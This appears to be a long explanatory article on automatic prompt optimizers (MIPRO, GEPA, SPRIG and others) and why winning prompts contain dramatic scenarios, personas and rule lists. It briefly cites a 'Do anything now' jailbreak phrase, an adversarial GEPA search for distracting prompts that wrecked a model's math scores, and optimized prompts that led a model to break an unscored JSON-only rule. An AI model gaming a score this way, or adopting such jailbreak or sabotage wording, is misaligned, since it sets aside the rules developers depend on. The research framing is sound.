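Comparing the optimizer's prompts with the best hand-written message errs the other way, against the optimizer. The best of the 60 messages scored 68 percent on the 50 evaluation questions and 70 percent on the set of 100. But it was picked for its scores on those same questions, so luck inflates its result, while the optimizer's prompts were not picked by their scores on the evaluation set. Measuring the starship prompt's 52 percent against that 68 percent therefore makes the prompt look worse than it is. The fairest baseline is one that nobody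 picked by its score, such as no message at all.

With the "even" or "odd" prompt, which was an instruction to add two numbers and output one of those two words, Mistral-7B scored 39 percent on the evaluation set, compared with 35 percent with no message. The answers to GSM8K questions are numbers, so a model that followed the instruction would have scored zero. Mistral-7B evidently did not follow it and relied on the examples in the rest of the prompt instead. The difference of four correct answers out of 100 could easily be chance. It seems that a prompt can win a search even when the model ignores its instructions, so the captain's log in the Star Trek prompt may not explain that prompt's score either.

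### How a prompt wins by luck

A search with 50 questions leaves a lot of room for luck. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 60 percent whichever prompt it gets. The standard error, the typical distance between its score on 50 random questions and its true accuracy, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 points. As in the earlier example with 16 prompts, the best of several probably owes part of its score to luck. Smith and Winkler illustrated this in 2006 with three options of equal value, in an example that EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* retells: the option with the highest estimate looks 0.85 standard errors too good on average. With 20 options the figure is about 1.87. Multiplied by 7 points, that comes to 13. If 20 equally good prompts had independent errors, the winner would score about 73 percent in the search and fall back to 60 on new questions.

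The starship prompt's score fell by 14 points, which is unremarkable for a prompt with no real advantage. Luck may not explain the whole drop, since the evaluation questions may have been harder, and two scores on different sets of 50 questions often differ by 10 points anyway.

In practice the 13 points are too many, because all the prompts in a search face the same questions. Some problems are easy for the model under any prompt and others are hopeless. If the sample happens to contain a lot of easy ones, every score goes up together, and no prompt gains on the rest. Luck can only pick a winner through questions that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong. Let $n$ be the number of questions, $d$ the share of them on which two prompts typically get different results, and $\kappa_K$ the multiplier for the best of $K$ options, 1.87 for 20. Then the winner's expected lead from luck is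 roughly

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

If two prompts are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they differ on 48 percent of questions, and the formula gives the 13-point lead. The lead falls to about 8 points if they differ on 20 percent of questions, and to about 6 if they differ on 10 percent.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that in paired comparisons, the noise in the difference between two systems can vanish if their results are perfectly correlated. Mistral-7B without chain of thought came close to this case on the sets of 10 and 25 questions, where its score was the same under all 60 messages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers report question-by-question differences whenever two models answer the same questions, since the extra precision takes no additional work.

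Llama2-70B's errors were also strongly correlated across the hand-written messages. With chain of thought, scores on 50 questions ranged from 56 to 68 percent, a spread of 12 points. Sixty equally good messages with independent errors would have had a spread of about 32 points.

These messages were near-copies of each other, though, while a starship scene is very different from an ordinary prompt. A strange prompt is likely to change the model's answers on more questions, for better and for worse, so its score can vary more by chance. If an ordinary prompt and a strange one are equally good and compete with many others, the strange one is therefore more likely to score highest. A noisy search may favor odd wording for this reason alone. Nobody has measured how large this effect was in Battle and Gollapudi's searches.

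A recent case closely resembles the worked example. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a page of written advice for the task model. It tried 20 edits on the same 50 math problems and raised accuracy on them by 6.0 points. To estimate how much luck alone could produce, they took the problem-by-problem differences between the final advice and the starting version, removed the average gain, flipped the signs at random and kept the best of 20 such simulated edits. They repeated this 20,000 times, and the median gain was 6.2 points. On held-out problems, the final advice raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

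The 6 points are about half the 13 in the worked example, mainly because the results overlapped so much. Judging by the published figures, the final advice changed the outcome on only three of the 50 problems, all for the better. Giummarra and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that replaces the multiplier $\kappa_K$ with $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$. For 20 tries, it gives 2.45 instead of 1.87. Hu and Tang note that the rule is accurate only when the number of tries is large.

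Some gains in a search reflect more than luck. In the same study, the GEPA optimizer fully tested only three candidates, on 100 problems, and the best one gained 6.0 points. That was more than luck alone produced in 95 percent of the simulations. Held-out accuracy rose from 85.2 to 90.8 percent.

GSM8K is now a poor benchmark for finding such gains. When Hu and Tang ran GEPA on it with a small recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, the model already scored 95 percent. GEPA used 16 questions to choose a prompt and reported a 6.2-point improvement, but the chosen prompt scored 0.9 points lower than the seed prompt on held-out questions.

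### Where the stories came from

Asked why a model would produce such a prompt, Battle called it "the $64 million question" in the report that GovTech reprinted. He suspected the training data, perhaps because *Star Trek* text on the internet tends to appear alongside correct information. Germain speculated that people may have written more accurate answers when someone threatened or encouraged them, and that models learned this pattern, but he couldn't see how that would apply to a captain's log. Both ideas try to account for a benefit that the evaluation scores don't show. It remains unclear why Llama2-70B wrote a space emergency for school arithmetic.

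Coverage of the life-or-death prompt missed that its answer prefix runs on, after the words "With great urgency," into an unrelated exercise. A "Basic Instruction" asks for a simple explanation of a medical condition. A "Proposed Instruction" then makes the model a volunteer at a community clinic, with an elderly patient who has just received a serious diagnosis and a family that is "worried sick". Both labels match fields in the meta-prompt that DSPy gives the proposer, Llama2-70B, which had evidently finished its prompt, kept writing, and invented another example of the same job. It added the anxious family without being asked to, for a task that no one was going to score. At least in this case, the melodrama came from the proposer before any selection took place.

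The meta-prompt may also have contributed, since it encourages the proposer to be creative, and two of the Llama2-13B prompts contain the phrase "clever and creative".

The particular story looks accidental. When the search used 100 questions instead of 50, the president's advisor replaced the starship, but both prompts described an emergency and appealed to the model's expertise. That would fit a proposer that tends to write dramatic prompts and a search that picks among them more or less at random. But the pattern rests on two of the four prompts that Llama2-70B wrote, and none of the eight from the smaller models has anything like it. The losing candidates would settle the question, but Battle and Gollapudi published only the winners.

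## What the prompt-writing model is told to write

Some prompts are dramatic because the optimizer's designers asked for drama. MIPRO, which is in the DSPy library that Battle and Gollapudi used, has a short list of writing tips for its proposer, one of which is to "include a high stakes scenario in which the LM must solve the task". An emergency in a MIPRO prompt may therefore not be evidence of anything about the task model, or even about the proposer's habits.

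### How MIPRO builds a prompt

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed MIPRO (Multi-prompt Instruction PRoposal Optimizer) for programs that call a language model several times. One of their test programs answers trivia questions from the HotPotQA dataset. The program writes a search query for Wikipedia, reads the results, writes a second query and answers. The queries and the answer each need an instruction, but the score depends only on the answer.

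MIPRO starts by collecting worked examples. It runs training questions through the program and keeps the runs that score well. Each of these runs includes the queries as well as the answer, so it provides an example of every step without anyone having to judge the queries.

Next, the proposer writes candidate instructions for each step. Its meta-prompt contains worked examples, the current instruction, a tip, and the proposer's own summaries of the training data and the program's code. To summarize the data, it reads the training questions in batches and notes patterns until it has replied "COMPLETE" five times, then condenses its notes to two or three sentences.

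In the last stage, MIPRO searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples. For HotPotQA, it had 30 candidate instructions and 30 sets of worked examples for each of two steps, which makes 810,000 combinations. It therefore uses Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model uses the results so far to predict which untried combinations are likely to score well. MIPRO tries each new combination on a small random batch of questions. At intervals, it takes the combination with the highest average score so far and tests it on the whole training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored highest in these full tests.

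This search only selects from instructions written before it begins, so it can't remove the melodrama from an instruction and keep the rest.

### The six tips

The tip has six possible values:

- None: the tip is blank.
- Creative: "Don't be afraid to be creative!"
- Simple: write something short and easy to follow.
- Description: put in plenty of information and detail.
- High stakes: include a high-stakes scenario.
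- Persona: give the model a relevant role, as in "You are a ..."

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues included the tips to make the candidates more varied and don't argue that high stakes or personas work. According to DSPy, the current version, MIPROv2, uses the tips by default and picks one at random. RubyDoc.info's *DSPy::Propose::GroundedProposer* lists the same six values for a Ruby version of the library and labels them compatible with the Python original.

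If all six are equally likely, about one candidate in six comes from a request for high stakes. Among ten candidates, the chance that at least one does is 84 percent. A developer who keeps the default settings may never learn of the request.

### What the importance scores measure

A variant called MIPRO++ searches for the best way to write instructions. In each trial, a Bayesian model picks a tip, the worked examples to show the proposer, whether to include each summary, and the proposer's temperature. The proposer writes a new instruction under those settings, and the instruction's score updates the Bayesian model's estimates. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues calculated how important each setting was on three tasks: HotPotQA, ScoNe (logic puzzles with nested negations) and HoVer (finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim).

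| Setting | ScoNe | HotPotQA | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples shown to the proposer (all steps added together) | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Tip | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Data summary | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Temperature | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues conclude that the examples and the tip mattered most. That is true of the three tasks taken together, but the data summary mattered most on ScoNe, and temperature mattered more than the tip on HoVer.

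These numbers don't show that the high-stakes tip helped. Optuna, the software library they used for the search, normally defines importance as the share of the variation in scores that a setting accounts for. For the tip, this is roughly

$$I_{\text{tip}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{tip} = t]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})}$$

The top line measures how much the average score differs from one tip to another, and the bottom line measures how much scores differ across all trials. Variance squares the differences, so it doesn't show whether a tip raised or lowered scores. Suppose that instructions written with five of the tips average 66 percent, while those written with the high-stakes tip average 72. The importance of the choice of tip would be the same if the high-stakes average were 60, provided the other variation stayed the same. It could also be high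 if the high-stakes tip made no difference and only the request for concise instructions affected scores.

### Which tips seem to have won

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran a version of MIPRO that optimizes only the instructions, and printed some of the prompts from one run on each of six tasks. They don't name the tip behind each prompt, but the wording often suggests it. The table shows the best proposal from each run, with scores on the training questions.

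| Task | Stakes in the best proposal | Seed (%) | Best proposal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe | None for the model, though a detective examines a crime scene | 57.0 | 65.4 |
| HotPotQA | None | 35.4 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA with formatting rules | None | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| HoVer | In two of four instructions | 30.2 | 35.0 |
| Iris species, with a misspelled name | A rare iris faces extinction | 34.7 | 45.3 |
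| Heart disease | In two of four instructions | 23.3 | 22.5 |

The high-stakes tip is easiest to recognize in HoVer, where one instruction begins with "the high stakes scenario where a claim states that a radio station played oldies". This nearly repeats the tip, even though the claim isn't urgent. The tip probably also led to the iris and heart-disease wording, which would mean it influenced three of the six best proposals. Those three beat their seeds by an average of 4.9 points, and the other three by 8.3. The comparison is very weak because the tasks differ and each was run only once, but it shows no sign that mentioning high stakes helped.

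The iris run is more informative because two of its prompts tell almost the same story. An early candidate asked the model to predict the species accurately "to save a critically endangered species from extinction" and scored the same as the seed. A later one, about a rare iris "on the brink of extinction", scored 10.7 points more, a difference of eight flowers out of 75. If the threat of extinction had caused the gain, the early candidate should have improved too.

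In the heart-disease run, two sets of four urgent instructions scored only 12.5 and 10.0 percent. One set told the model to "make a decisive call", which could discourage it from admitting doubt. But the instructions also contained invented patients, such as a 50-year-old man with angina. The low scores probably had little to do with medicine, since guessing yes or no should get about half the answers right. Most of the failures must have come from something like the format of the answers. Choosing good worked examples without changing the instructions raised the average to 78.4 percent.

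None of the printed prompts uses the "You are a ..." formula from the persona tip. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues printed only a few candidates from each run, so prompts with personas may have scored lower than other candidates, or the proposer may have written few of them.

A winning instruction can also replace the developer's rules with new ones. In the formatting task, the seed told the model to write people's names in lowercase, leave punctuation out of place names, end dates with "Peace!" and put everything else in capitals. The best proposal asked for lowercase only when the answer was the GDP of the country where the first female Nobel laureate in physics was born, and capitals in every other case. It scored nearly twice as high as the seed. Perhaps Llama-3-8B, the small task model, could follow this simpler rule more reliably, even though the rule was wrong for many answers.

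### What other designers ask for

Promptbreeder starts its search with two handwritten lists, one of mutation prompts and one of "thinking styles". To create each initial prompt, it joins a random entry from each list to a description of the task. The thinking styles are mostly sober questions, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" The mutation prompts are more playful. One is an order to rephrase an instruction without using any of the same words "or you're fired", and another is a question about how the model would help someone "cheat" on the instruction.

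The first of these threatens the proposer, not the task model, but the proposer can copy such wording into the prompts it writes. In Morain and Ventura's joke experiment, it copied a penalty from its own meta-prompt into the winning prompt. The request about cheating comes closer to loosening norms than any of MIPRO's tips. Neither seems to have influenced Promptbreeder's best arithmetic prompt, which is the single word "SOLUTION".

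GEPA, the optimizer behind some of the long chess prompts, has a much plainer default template, which DSPy prints in full. The proposer receives the current instruction and the task model's responses, with feedback on each. It is then told to write a new instruction that covers the input format, a detailed description of the task, any specialized facts, and any strategy that would work on other questions. The template contains no request for stakes, a persona or creativity. Developers can replace it with their own. If a prompt written with the default template contains a threat or a fictional character, the idea came from the proposer or from the examples and feedback.

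### Traces of the meta-prompt

Pieces of the meta-prompt sometimes end up in the finished prompt, which can explain odd wording. MIPRO's meta-prompt states that the new instruction "will be used to prompt a Language Model". All four ScoNe proposals that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues printed contain an order to "prompt the language model", which makes no sense because the task model is supposed to solve the puzzle itself. One heart-disease instruction says to "prompt the LM with the scenario of a critical care situation", apparently because the proposer passed on the high-stakes tip instead of following it.

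The life-or-death prompt from 2024 probably has a different origin. Battle and Gollapudi don't name the DSPy optimizer they used, but the labels that leaked into the answer prefix are further evidence that it was COPRO. "Proposed Instruction" comes straight after "Basic Instruction", as in COPRO's first meta-prompt, whereas MIPRO's meta-prompt has the tip between those two fields. COPRO's meta-prompts, which DSPy reproduces, contain no request for high stakes or a role. Their only advice on style is to be creative, which is also one of MIPRO's six tips.

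The labels also suggest when the proposer wrote the prompt. In DSPy's published source code, the "Basic Instruction" field appears only in the first round, when the proposer is given the starting instruction but no training questions or scores. In later rounds it is given earlier attempts and their scores instead. Llama2-70B therefore probably wrote the endangered advisor into the prompt before COPRO had scored any prompts, in which case it can't have learned from the search that emergencies raise scores.

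The leaked health clinic scene turned a plain request for an explanation into a family drama, and it is a small sample of what this proposer produced as an improvement. But the proposer had just written the life-or-death prompt, and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the two scenes are closer to one piece of evidence for a habit than to two.

### How to tell a habit from a benefit

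An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by running many searches with several prompt-writing models, with and without the high-stakes tip, while keeping the task model, questions and scoring rule the same. Researchers would save every candidate prompt, including those that weren't selected.

If the tip causes the drama, most of it should disappear when the tip is removed. If the drama comes from the proposer's habits, it should remain without the tip but vary between proposers. If drama helps the task model, dramatic prompts should make up a larger share of the winning prompts than of the candidates, whichever proposer wrote them.

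Suppose one candidate in six is dramatic and drama has no effect on the score. Thirty separate searches should then produce about five dramatic winners, and the chance of getting ten or more would be only about 2 percent. Even ten dramatic winners would not prove that drama helps, because unusual prompts may win noisy searches more often by luck. The researchers would still have to delete the dramatic sentences from the winners and compare both versions on held-out questions.

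This experiment has already been partly done in the OPRO searches. Swapping the proposer while keeping the tasks and scoring the same greatly changed how often winning prompts called for accuracy or precision. This shows that the proposer strongly affects style, though not that it affects drama in particular.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also ran OPRO with a stripped-down meta-prompt that contained only worked examples and past instructions with their scores. Held-out scores were higher than with the fuller version on ScoNe (76.1 percent versus 73.5) but lower on HotPotQA (36.0 versus 39.0) and HoVer (25.7 versus 32.5). The stripped-down version omitted the data and program summaries along with any tip, so the tip's contribution can't be determined from these results.

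## Which ingredients survive selection

A winning prompt shows what survived a search, but not how often similar wording lost. Measuring survival requires a search that starts with known numbers of each kind of sentence. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) came closest, starting with equal numbers of nine kinds of sentence, including roles, emotional appeals and high-stakes scenarios, and tracking which became more common. Step-by-step instructions did, while the search picked roles far less often than random selection would have.

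SPRIG (System Prompt Refinement for Increased Generalization) searches for a single system prompt that helps with many tasks, while most optimizers write a prompt for one task.

### Nine kinds of sentence

Zhang and colleagues collected 300 sentences, many of them from earlier research, and sorted them into nine categories. GPT-4o then wrote more until every category had 1,000, so that none began with an advantage in numbers.

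The categories cover most of the odd wording found in optimized prompts. "This is important to my career" belongs to the emotion category, and "The fate of the world depends on your answer being correct" belongs to the scenario category. The jailbreak category contains attempts to talk a model out of the rules it was trained to follow, such as "Do anything now", and the safety category contains reminders that reinforce those rules, such as "If you are unsure, say 'I don't know'."

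Some boundaries between categories are unclear. OPRO's famous phrase, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", counts as chain of thought. The promise of a $200 tip appears as a scenario in the list of collected sentences, but as an example of a jailbreak in the instructions to GPT-4o.

### How SPRIG searches

Testing 9,000 prompts on 42 benchmarks in every round would take far too long, so SPRIG uses a second, smaller model to guess which prompts are good. To train this ranker, Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 prompts by joining random sentences, up to 30 at a time, and measured how well each one worked. They then showed the ranker 100,000 pairs of these prompts. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

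$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p_{\text{better}}) - r(p_{\text{worse}}) - m\big)$$

where $r(p)$ is the ranker's rating of prompt $p$, $m$ is the gap between the two measured scores, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $L$ is small only if the better prompt's rating is well ahead. If one prompt scored 86 percent and the other 80, $m$ is 6, and a rating lead of less than 6 is penalized more heavily than a larger one.

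On new prompts, the ranker's order had an average correlation of 0.59 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing. The ranker is accurate enough to discard many weak prompts, but it must also discard some good ones.

The search starts with the 9,000 sentences as one-sentence prompts and runs for 25 rounds. In each round, the ranker discards the lower-ranked half of the prompts. SPRIG then refills the population with altered copies of the best prompts. About four in five alterations are crossovers, which mix sentences from two prompts. The rest add, delete, reorder, rephrase or merge sentences. Finally, SPRIG tests 100 randomly chosen prompts on the benchmarks and uses their scores to train the ranker further.

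Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately for three task models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B. All are small open models from 2024.

### What spread and what disappeared

Chain-of-thought sentences and "behavioral" sentences, which cover how to approach an answer (e.g. "Before you respond, rephrase the question"), multiplied fastest and settled at around two or three per prompt. Descriptions of a good property, such as "You are empathetic", spread more slowly and settled at about one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the search made little use of roles, even though companies often recommend them or put them in default prompts.

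The three winning prompts contain eight sentences in total, all about method. Llama's winner is "Decompose the question into smaller, logical steps to find the solution", followed by a paraphrase. Mistral's includes the phrase that APE found in 2022, "Let's work this out in a step by step way". Qwen's begins with "Ask clarifying questions if the problem statement is ambiguous", which survived selection even though it is useless on a benchmark where nobody answers the model's questions.

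None of the eight sentences is an emotional appeal, scenario, jailbreak or safety reminder. If the search had drawn eight at random from the nine categories, the chance of avoiding all four would be just under 1 percent. The sentences within a prompt aren't independent draws, so the real chance is somewhat higher.

The absence of jailbreaks is relevant to drift because jailbreaks could have raised the score. Several of the benchmarks ask the model to spot sexism, sexual content or offensive tweets, and an overcautious model might decline to label such texts. No sentence in the winning prompts tries to remove that caution. The prompts also contain no safety reminders, but omitting them leaves the model's trained habits in place. On wording, this result favors the rival hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the winning prompts changed how the models handle harmful requests.

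An ingredient's survival also doesn't reliably show that it helps. Crossover copies several sentences together, so a useless sentence can spread alongside a useful one. A category that does no harm can still lose to one that did better. Step-by-step instructions may also have less of an advantage with current reasoning models.

### An earlier search kept a dystopia

Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2024) found, in the first version of *SPRIG*, that a good system prompt has several good-property sentences, about one role sentence and about one chain-of-thought sentence. Mistral's winning prompt also included a science-fiction premise: "You're in a dystopia where no AI is left alive."

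That search used only the 300 collected sentences, nearly half of which described good properties. The table compares this starting pool with the winning prompts from both versions. The winning sentences were labeled by hand.

| Category | 2024 pool | 2024 winners | 2026 winners (1,000 of each kind in the pool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good property | 146 | 7 | 0 |
| Role | 43 | 1 | 0 |
| Style | 22 | 2 | 0 |
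| Emotion | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Jailbreak | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioral | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 18 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 300 | 16 | 8 |

Good-property sentences made up 49 percent of the 2024 pool and 44 percent of the winning sentences, so their share of the pool is enough to explain their apparent success. Chance could also explain the dystopian scenario, since sixteen random draws from that pool would include at least one scenario about half the time. Even in 2024, behavioral and chain-of-thought sentences did better than their share of the pool would predict, making up 11 percent of the pool and 31 percent of the winning sentences.

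The search procedure also changed between the two versions, so the pool may not account for the whole difference. Still, the comparison is a reason to be careful when interpreting any optimized prompt. The final prompt depends heavily on the candidates available to the search, and in most optimizers a proposer with its own tendencies generates those candidates.

### How much the surviving sentences helped

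Zhang and colleagues averaged scores across all 42 benchmarks and three models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.597 with "Let's think step by step", and 0.629 with SPRIG's prompts. The hand-written phrase thus gives about 70 percent of SPRIG's gain. The remaining 0.03 is statistically reliable, since Zhang and colleagues compared the prompts benchmark by benchmark. ProTeGi, an optimizer that writes separate instructions for each task, reached 0.654, and combining it with SPRIG reached 0.671. Math and reasoning improved most, while factual knowledge improved least, probably because no wording can supply a fact the model never learned.

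SPRIG's prompts outperformed "Let's think step by step" only on the models they were optimized for. Mistral-Nemo improved by 0.12 with its own prompt, 0.06 with Llama's and 0.01 with Qwen's, compared with 0.06 with "Let's think step by step". In all six pairings of a model with another model's prompt, the prompt did no better than that phrase. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant improvement when they tried the prompts on larger models from the same three families, with about 70 billion parameters or more.

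Zhang and colleagues also recorded the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They did this for 420 questions and plotted the states along the two directions in which they varied most. "Let's think step by step" moved the whole cloud of points, and SPRIG's prompt moved it further, into a new area. ProTeGi's task instructions barely moved it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system prompt selects a broad region of behavior and that task instructions make fine adjustments within it.

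This shift can't show whether a norm has weakened. Making the model begin with reasoning instead of an answer would probably be enough to change its hidden states. The two plotted directions have no known connection to refusing or admitting doubt, and the questions came from ordinary benchmarks. A test of norms would need harmful requests, unanswerable questions, and a direction already known to predict how the model handles them.

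### GEPA turns failures into rules

SPRIG mostly recombines existing sentences. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), the optimizer with the plain template and the long chess prompts, has a proposer read the task model's mistakes and write new instructions in response (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025).

GEPA picks an existing prompt, runs it on three training questions, and passes the results to the proposer with written feedback. On HotpotQA, the feedback lists the Wikipedia articles the program still hasn't found. The proposer rewrites the prompt, and GEPA tries the new version on the same three questions. If the score goes up, GEPA adds the new prompt to its collection and tests it on a larger set of selection questions. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on that larger set.

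The choice of which prompt to rewrite next is unusual. GEPA doesn't always take the one with the best average. For each selection question, it notes which prompts have the top score, and it drops any prompt that another one matches or beats everywhere. It then picks prompt $p$ with probability

$$P(p) = \frac{f(p)}{\sum_q f(q)}$$

where $f(p)$ is the number of questions on which $p$ has the top score, and the sum runs over all the remaining prompts. A prompt that is mediocre overall but handles one awkward question better than any other can therefore still have descendants. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always rewrote the best prompt. It may also be one reason that GEPA's prompts collect so many special cases.

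With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2 percent, and MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7.

### What GEPA's prompts contain

Two optimized prompts from Agrawal and colleagues show the style. One is for the step in HotpotQA that writes a second search query. Its seed was one line naming the inputs and the output, and the optimized version fills most of a page. The other is for PUPA, a task in which a trusted model rewrites a user's request so that a more powerful outside model can help without learning anything private. Its seed had two sentences, and the optimized version has more than 800 words.

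| Kind of content | HotpotQA search prompt | PUPA privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Task rules | Look for what the first search missed | Replace all names with general descriptions |
| Edge cases | If the summary covers a parish but the question is about the region, search for the region | If a text for translation contains internal product names, replace them |
| Format | One clear question or a phrase of keywords | A paragraph of reasoning, then the rewritten request |
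| Persona | None | None |
| Stakes or threats | None | None |

Nearly all of this counts as procedure under the deletion test. Someone who had never done the job would learn something from almost every line, although the privacy prompt is very repetitive. MIPROv2's prompt for the same HotpotQA step opens with "You are an expert multi-hop question answering system", which seems to come from its persona tip. GEPA scored 69 percent on HotpotQA and MIPROv2 scored 58 percent, but the two prompts differ in too many ways to isolate the persona's effect.

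The privacy prompt became stricter during the search because the score for PUPA combines the quality of the final answer with a penalty for leaking personal information. The first rewrite raised the selection score from 82.3 to 91.0 percent. A later version added that the model must remove names fully, not just lightly disguise them. The prompt drifted in the opposite direction from the one the drift hypothesis predicts, but for the same reason, which is that the wording followed the score.

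The same prompt also shows a side effect of learning from examples. To explain how to hide names, it gives a person's full name, apparently copied from a training request, and the phrase that should replace it. The trusted model was allowed to see that name, but anyone who reads the published prompt can see it too. The score penalized leaks in the rewritten requests but not in the prompt itself.

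GEPA's rules transfer between models better than SPRIG's phrases do, probably because a rule about the task helps any model that can follow it, while the effect of a phrase that only gets a model started depends on that model's quirks. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts on Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average gain was 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But the evidence is mixed, since Marchenko and Somov found no transfer for their four prompts.

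### The personas in the chess prompts

GEPA's prompts sometimes contain personas. Lesort and colleagues had a language model sort the sentences of their winning chess prompts into format instructions, chess advice, examples and personas. The GEPA prompts contained chess advice, format instructions and a persona. The prompts from SIMBA, which adds rules and worked examples after comparing good and bad attempts, consisted mainly of chess advice and examples.

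Lesort and colleagues ran each optimizer in its recommended configuration, and GEPA's default template doesn't ask for a persona, so the idea most likely came from the proposer, Gemini 3.5 Flash. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, the printed GEPA prompts had no persona. The tasks also differed, so this is only suggestive, but it matches the OPRO searches, where changing the proposer changed the style.

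The chess personas are weak evidence of whether roles help, because GEPA's proposer rewrites the whole prompt at once, and a role at the top survives if the rules beneath it are good. SPRIG can drop a role and keep the sentences around it, so its low count of roles is better evidence, even though its models are older. The chess benchmark's largest gain also came from prompts without a persona.

A GEPA search produced the chess benchmark's best average for four of the eight models, but the gains were only about 2 points or less. Lesort and colleagues also tested winning prompts on other models, and scores rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt selected for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but lowered scores for five of seven other models.

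### Reasoning survives even when a rule forbids it

Instructions to reason before answering did well in SPRIG's search, and they also appear where the developer has ruled them out. In the study by Han and Kim, the HotpotQA prompts included a rule to output only a JSON object (a standard data format), but compliance was not scored. GEPA, MIPRO and a third optimizer, TextGrad, all produced prompts that still contained the rule but led the model to break it by reasoning first.

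When the model had enough room to finish, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 19 percent with the original prompt to 62 percent with GEPA's. But in 39 percent of its outputs under GEPA's prompts, the model put reasoning before the object, which causes a strict program to fail. The model didn't follow the format strictly under the original prompt either. It usually wrapped the object in a code marker, but a program can easily strip that off.

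The optimizers gained points by sacrificing compliance with a rule that the score didn't cover. The rule was about format and wasn't a trained norm, but the mechanism is the same one behind the drift hypothesis, and it required no explicit instruction to disobey.

### Rules that don't help

Much of an optimized prompt now consists of phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not". *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared consecutive versions of prompts, sorted inserted phrases like these into four types, and estimated how each type was related to performance, after adjusting for differences that existed before each edit.

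On math tasks, edits that added reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with scores 0.103 lower after adjustment. Most of this difference came from one benchmark, MultiArith, and the difference on GSM8K was close to zero. On logic tasks, requests to be brief or simple were associated with scores 0.083 lower, perhaps because shorter answers leave out reasoning that these tasks need. The study adjusted for known differences but didn't assign edits at random, so the reminders may not have caused the drop. For example, a proposer might add them mostly when it can't generate better edits.

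Irrelevant sentences in a prompt can do a lot of damage. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the goal of the prompt optimizer GEPA, having it look for distracting additions that lower a model's score without contradicting the task. It found a prompt that placed remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around an ordinary format instruction. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME, a difficult math competition, fell from 76 to 10 percent, mainly because the model ended most replies with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of its answer. An irrelevant sentence in a winning prompt therefore happened to do little harm on the questions used in the search, but it may do more on other questions or with another model.

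### From phrases to rule lists

Optimized instructions have become much longer, from about ten words in OPRO's winning phrase for GSM8K to more than 800 in GEPA's privacy prompt. Agrawal and colleagues also note that earlier optimized instructions helped mostly by including something close to worked examples, whereas GEPA's often state detailed rules. They attribute the change to newer models' ability to follow instructions and reflect on their own output.

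Prompt length depends on the task as well as the date. SPRIG's 2026 prompts are only two or three sentences long because they each cover 42 tasks, which share no facts or formats that a prompt could list. Long lists appear when a proposer gets detailed feedback about one task. Whole prompts haven't always grown, since worked examples take up even more space than rules. GEPA's prompts are up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's, which consist mostly of examples.

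Some optimizers now maintain a body of notes for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced one such method, in which a model generates attempts, reflects on them and curates what it has learned. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also evolves the procedure for writing the notes. The finished notes range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

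Prompts this long are harder for people to review, which weakens one of the safeguards against drift, although their length doesn't show how much of the text is framing. A person can judge "Take a deep breath" at a glance, but 86,000 tokens is as long as a novel, at the usual rate of about three words to four tokens. A reviewer could easily miss one line that tells the model never to admit a gap in its knowledge.

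## Experiments on threats, tips and emotional appeals

An optimizer can keep a useless sentence because the same prompt contains a useful one. The direct way to test a sentence is to ask a model the same questions with and without it. Since 2023, researchers have tested pleas about a user's career, promised tips, insults and death threats this way. If one of these reliably raised scores, an optimizer would tend to keep it.

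### EmotionPrompt and its 115 percent

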